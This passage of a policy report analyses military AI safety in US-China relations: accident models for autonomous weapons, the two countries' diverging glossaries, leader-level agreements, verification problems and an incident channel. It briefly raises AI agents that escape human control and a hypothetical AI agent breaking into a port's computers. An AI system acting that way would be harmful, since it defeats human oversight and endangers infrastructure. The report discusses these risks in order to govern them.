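where $k$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly commanders respond to safety. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, safer weapons cause fewer accidents in total. If it is above 1, they cause more. For example, suppose researchers cut the accident rate per use from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, use roughly triples and accidents fall by 68 per cent. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, use rises about sixteenfold and accidents increase by 58 per cent.

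Nobody has published an estimate of $\varepsilon$ for autonomous weapons. The model also covers only accidents. Whenever $\varepsilon$ is positive, a safer weapon does more of the harm its users intend. Whether that makes a war worse depends on what the weapon replaces. An accurate drone could spare civilians if it replaces an unguided bomb, but it could kill more of them if it is used for strikes that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

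Whether methods should be shared freely also depends on the kind of limit they enforce. Most limits in the simulation studies protect the user's own machine, and for these the worry about usability is well founded. A limit that keeps aircraft out of another country's airspace, or requires a recent photograph before a strike, protects other people and can disadvantage the attacker, as the closed airspace did in the Turkish air strike study. The case for sharing is much stronger for limits like these, although the same filter can often enforce either kind. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) likewise considers the risks of cooperation area by area.

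Better evidence would have to come from systems in use. If an air force installed an override in one squadron at a time, analysts could compare the number of missions, accidents and unintended engagements before and after each installation, with the remaining squadrons as a control group. They would also need to know which missions commanders had previously refused because they didn't trust the system, and whether the new missions replaced strikes by other weapons. For China, tender documents might show whether the PLA makes proof of safety a condition of purchase, since McFaul and colleagues note that they describe what the PLA wants in more detail than award notices do.

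## What this means for talks between states

Export rules let engineers in both the United States and China read the published equations for an override. Negotiating a rule about overrides would be harder, because officials would first have to agree on what words such as "control" and "safe" mean. American and Chinese experts have worked on that vocabulary for years, and the two governments have made several short statements that depend on it.

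### Two glossaries

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. Diplomats use the term "Track II" for such meetings, where former officials and other experts talk and neither government is bound by what they say. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026.

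The teams soon noticed that they used the same words differently. Each side wrote its own glossary rather than negotiate joint definitions, starting with six terms that they discussed in Munich in February 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The five recognised nuclear powers had already published a shared glossary of nuclear terms, but that took them ten years, as Xiao Qian of CISS recalled in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). In February 2025 the teams proposed 20 more terms, about risk, and each side defined nine of them (Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025)).

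The table compares entries from Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) with entries from two Chinese reports by Tsinghua CISS, *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). None of the three is official, but the Chinese working group included two researchers from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels, so its definitions probably reflect some military thinking.

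| Term | American glossary | Chinese glossaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned system | A powered system that performs missions with no operator aboard; excludes missiles | Nearly the same wording, but with no exclusion for missiles |
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and engages targets without further human intervention | No single definition; divides such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable |
| Meaningful human control | Operators decide consciously, know enough to act lawfully, and use a tested weapon they have trained on | People confirm at critical points, such as before a strike |
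| Controllability | People can understand, regulate and manage how the system decides | People can direct, supervise, suspend or terminate the system |
| Reliability | Has well-defined uses and passes tests within them | Achieves its goals in various conditions, resists attack and has a fallback |
| Loss of control | People can't direct or oversee the system | The same, plus cases where AI gives extremists knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons |

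"Unmanned system" is the closest match, but the two sides could still misunderstand each other. If they agreed to announce exercises involving unmanned systems, the Chinese wording could cover cruise missiles, which the American wording would exclude.

The entries on human control differ more. An officer who confirms a target three times in 20 seconds, with no evidence except the computer's recommendation, would satisfy the Chinese wording but not the American one. If a well-informed commander launches a tested weapon into an area that holds only enemy tanks, and the weapon picks a tank two hours later, the American definition arguably allows this, while the Chinese one requires someone to confirm before the strike.

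Official American policy on controllability has since moved closer to the Chinese glossary. The Brookings entry requires people to understand how a system decides, which nobody can fully do with a large neural network. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, requires only that people can monitor and correct the system.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and one problem this caused was inconsistent translation. The Chinese glossary quotes two passages from China's 2022 paper for the UN weapons talks. In the English version, the weapons must be used "safely" in one passage and be "secure" in the other, though the original word is almost certainly *anquan* in both. An American reader could think the second passage is about hackers.

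The bigger problem was disagreement over what "safety" covers. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by someone who has taken part in unofficial talks, reports that Chinese participants discussing "AI safety" mostly raised content rules, model registration, copyright and American chip restrictions, while the Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and agents that escape human control. A better translation would not have helped much, because the two sides had different problems in mind.

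China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) similarly warns that the search for common ground can hide differences in how China views AI and its strategic importance. The warning concerns a Chinese industry pledge on "AI safety and security", in which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a surprising consensus between developers in the two countries.

The glossaries are still useful, mainly for finding such differences before they come up in a negotiation. The dialogue's most practical exercise may have been an earlier one, in which each team wrote a memo on how it thought AI systems fail. The memos made it harder to believe that a rival didn't understand the dangers and was cutting corners. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the talks, explained that a country that believes this about its rival has an incentive to rush its own systems into service.

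### What the leaders have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs, the American side raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the think tank's China centre, calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, which let each side arrive expecting a different agenda.

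In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached the same position by April of that year, and Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, presents the presidents' statement as one of the dialogue's successes. The timing is consistent with his claim, but the United States had already adopted a similar policy in 2022, so Washington conceded little by making the statement.

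The Lima statement needed hardly any shared vocabulary, because both sides know what a decision to use nuclear weapons is. But it covers only that decision, and Qi Haotian of Peking University points out in the 2026 Tsinghua report that AI can enter a nuclear system at many other points. If an AI model wrongly detected incoming missiles, the president would still make the decision, but on false information. People approved the strike on the school in Minab under much the same conditions.

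After little official contact on AI safety in 2025, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart government talks. During Xi's visit to the United States in September, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with an exchange scheduled for November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both, but does not define an AI incident. Given the two glossaries, if a chatbot explained nerve agents to a terrorist, one government might report it as a loss of control and the other might regard it as ordinary crime. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reports that the two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

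The broadest commitment is the least certain. On 20 November, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

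*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI, and it's unclear whether that includes a small network steering a drone. Bessent added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which suggests that it could be autonomous for minor ones.

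"Involved" is just as vague. If it means that a person must approve every strike, the agreement would forbid weapons that Directive 3000.09 permits, and neither government has announced such a change. If it means only that a person must take part at some stage, a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon is involved, and so were the people who approved the Minab strike. The second reading seems more likely, and it would rule out almost nothing that either military does today.

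### Wider talks

The United States and China have both stopped endorsing the agreements produced at the main international summits on military AI, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). Both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. The declaration sets out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and thorough testing. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already requires much of this, so the United States probably didn't refuse to sign because it disagreed with the contents.

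A UN expert group has met in Geneva since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons under a treaty on conventional weapons. Its latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a decision, and the talks have not produced binding rules. In late 2025, more than 150 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it.

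Many states in Geneva favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. China likewise divides them into unacceptable and acceptable weapons, but the effect of such a division depends on which weapons a state counts as unacceptable. A weapon with a working off-switch falls outside the Chinese ban even if it chooses all its own targets, so a state could sincerely support a ban in these terms without giving up any weapon it wants.

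### Why outsiders can't easily check

If a government announced that its new combat drone was safe, other governments would first have trouble establishing whether the drone used AI. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson), Kahl notes that a platform with AI software looks much like one without it, and that the same software may run on civilian and military networks. Observers also can't see whether a person approved a strike. Sun Chenghao of CISS writes in the same collection that many systems nominally under human control give people little chance to intervene, and that states should have to demonstrate human control rather than assert it.

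Inspectors could learn more by examining the software, but the owner has good reason to refuse, because an enemy who knew exactly when an override takes over could trigger it on purpose. Some Chinese experts also worry that joint tests of civilian models would give American intelligence a way into Chinese companies, according to Geopolitechs. They consider inspection of a model's internal workings unacceptable. However, promises are hard to enforce without inspection.

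Published test results don't solve the problem, because the owner decides which results to publish. A drone with a true violation rate of 5 per cent has only a 4.85 per cent chance of completing 59 trials cleanly, so a clean series is normally good evidence of a lower rate. But if the owner ran 20 such series and published only the best, the chance of having at least one clean series to show would be

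$$1-(1-0.0485)^{20} \approx 0.63.$$

An outsider who saw only the 59 clean trials couldn't tell the difference.

The owner could partly remedy this by announcing the number of trials in advance and giving its rival a *hash* of the software, a short code that a standard program calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, so the owner couldn't quietly replace a version that had failed. The rival can't reconstruct the software from the code. But the rival would still have to trust the reported results, and would need access to the drone to check that it flies with the same software.

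Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist on cyberspace, said in the 2025 Brookings discussion that governments had spent years on rules for responsible behaviour online, couldn't verify whether others followed them, and ended up accusing one another. He thinks AI safety offers better common ground because it is more technical. This is only partly true for weapons. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Yuan (2026) describes a concern among Chinese analysts that neither side can accurately judge the basis of the other's AI decisions, which would make a crisis less stable.

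Some limits are much easier to check than others. If a state promised to keep its uncrewed aircraft ten kilometres from a border, its neighbour could check by radar without knowing anything about the aircraft's software. The neighbour would have no similar way to check a promise to identify targets correctly until something went wrong. Outsiders can therefore verify mostly limits on movement, which tells them little about the risk of unintended engagements.

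### What rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines whether joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to cause harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. The paper is not mainly about weapons, but the same questions also apply to three products of military safety research.

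| Item | Dangerous capabilities | Sensitive information | Opportunity for harm | What rivals could share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test statistics | Little risk from the methods | Results can reveal when a weapon fails | An enemy could create those conditions | How to count trials and violations, without results for particular weapons |
| Override designs | A tuned override could make a rival's weapons more usable | Thresholds reveal when the override acts | An enemy could trigger it deliberately | General mathematics, and limits that protect other countries |
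| Incident reports | Little risk | Time and place can reveal deployments | A state could disguise an attack as an accident | A short standard form with few technical details |

In talks about test statistics, the useful thing to exchange is the testing method. Kahl proposes that the two countries share their principles for testing military AI and documents about the process, but no code. Qi would go slightly further, eventually allowing limited sharing of test practices and safety information about algorithms. If both militaries reported how many test series failed as well as the one that succeeded, for example, each could interpret the other's claims more accurately.

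Override designs are the least promising of the three, because the details that remain secret would make a rival's weapons more effective. An exception is a limit that protects the other country. Two air forces that wanted to keep their drones out of each other's airspace would both gain from agreeing on the boundary and on what a drone does after it loses its radio link.

Incident reports carry little risk of spreading technology, and the two governments have already agreed to create a channel for them. Qi suggests using the channel for the narrow purpose of establishing whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, while questions of blame could wait. A first message would include the time window, the affected sector, how confident the sender is about the cause, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain the problem.

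The receiving side must then decide whether to believe it. Suppose its analysts think that an accident and an attack are equally likely when a drone crosses the border. If the other country would always call after an accident, and would make the same call after an attack with probability $q$, then a call raises the probability of an accident to

$$\frac{1}{1+q}.$$

If an attacker would lie half the time, the probability rises only to 67 per cent. If the call comes with a step an attacker would take only one time in ten, such as ordering the drone to ditch in view of the other side's radar, it rises to 91 per cent. The form should therefore prioritise facts and actions the receiver can check.

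Reporting failures that never cross a border would also help. Sun proposes a log of cases in which a system's decisions differ greatly from what its operators expected, such as when a drone misidentifies a target. The log would capture failures that simulation studies rarely measure, but a military would probably be reluctant to reveal them to a rival.

### Should military AI be part of safety talks?

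Sun would rather keep most military matters out of the talks. In the 2026 Tsinghua report, he advises the two countries to build on principles they already share rather than rush into detailed military talks or technical cooperation. His best argument is that nuclear and other strategic systems are too sensitive for much openness, while both countries want to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. A dispute over drones could end talks that might have reduced that risk. Military links can also drive away civilian experts, a risk CISS already runs because it is on the Pentagon's 1286 list.

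Talks between states can't easily leave out military AI because the same model can do both civilian and military work, as Claude did inside Maven. If an AI agent broke into a port's computers, the victims might not know for days whether a company or an armed force was running it.

Qi wants military AI to become a core subject of security talks, on a par with nuclear weapons. Two armed forces that meet regularly at sea and in the air could have a fatal accident at any time, and fast automated responses could make it worse before anyone understood what had happened. The two countries also have an earlier success to build on, since their clearest AI agreement so far concerns nuclear weapons. But that agreement required no inspection and no change in American policy, while talks about autonomous drones would require both sides to discuss weapons they are racing to build.

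A third approach is to discuss military and civilian AI on separate tracks. Kahl proposes military measures, including notice of drone swarm exercises and a pledge that a person will authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters. He also wants the two countries to cooperate in parallel on keeping advanced civilian models under control. The September arrangements already have roughly this form, with an AI dialogue and a separate military memorandum. Separate tracks also allow different people to attend. China-US Focus notes that most participants in unofficial AI dialogues are foreign policy and military professionals, who are not the right people to compare methods for testing language models.

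Keeping talks on separate tracks protects them less than it seems to, because leaders can halt every track at once. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military meetings and also suspended talks on climate change.

Separate tracks still look like the best of the three options. They let civilian talks continue through an ordinary disagreement about weapons while still addressing military accidents. Only the incident channel should not be divided, because in the first hours after an incident the reporting country may not know whether the software was civilian or military, and a form that required it to choose would delay the report.
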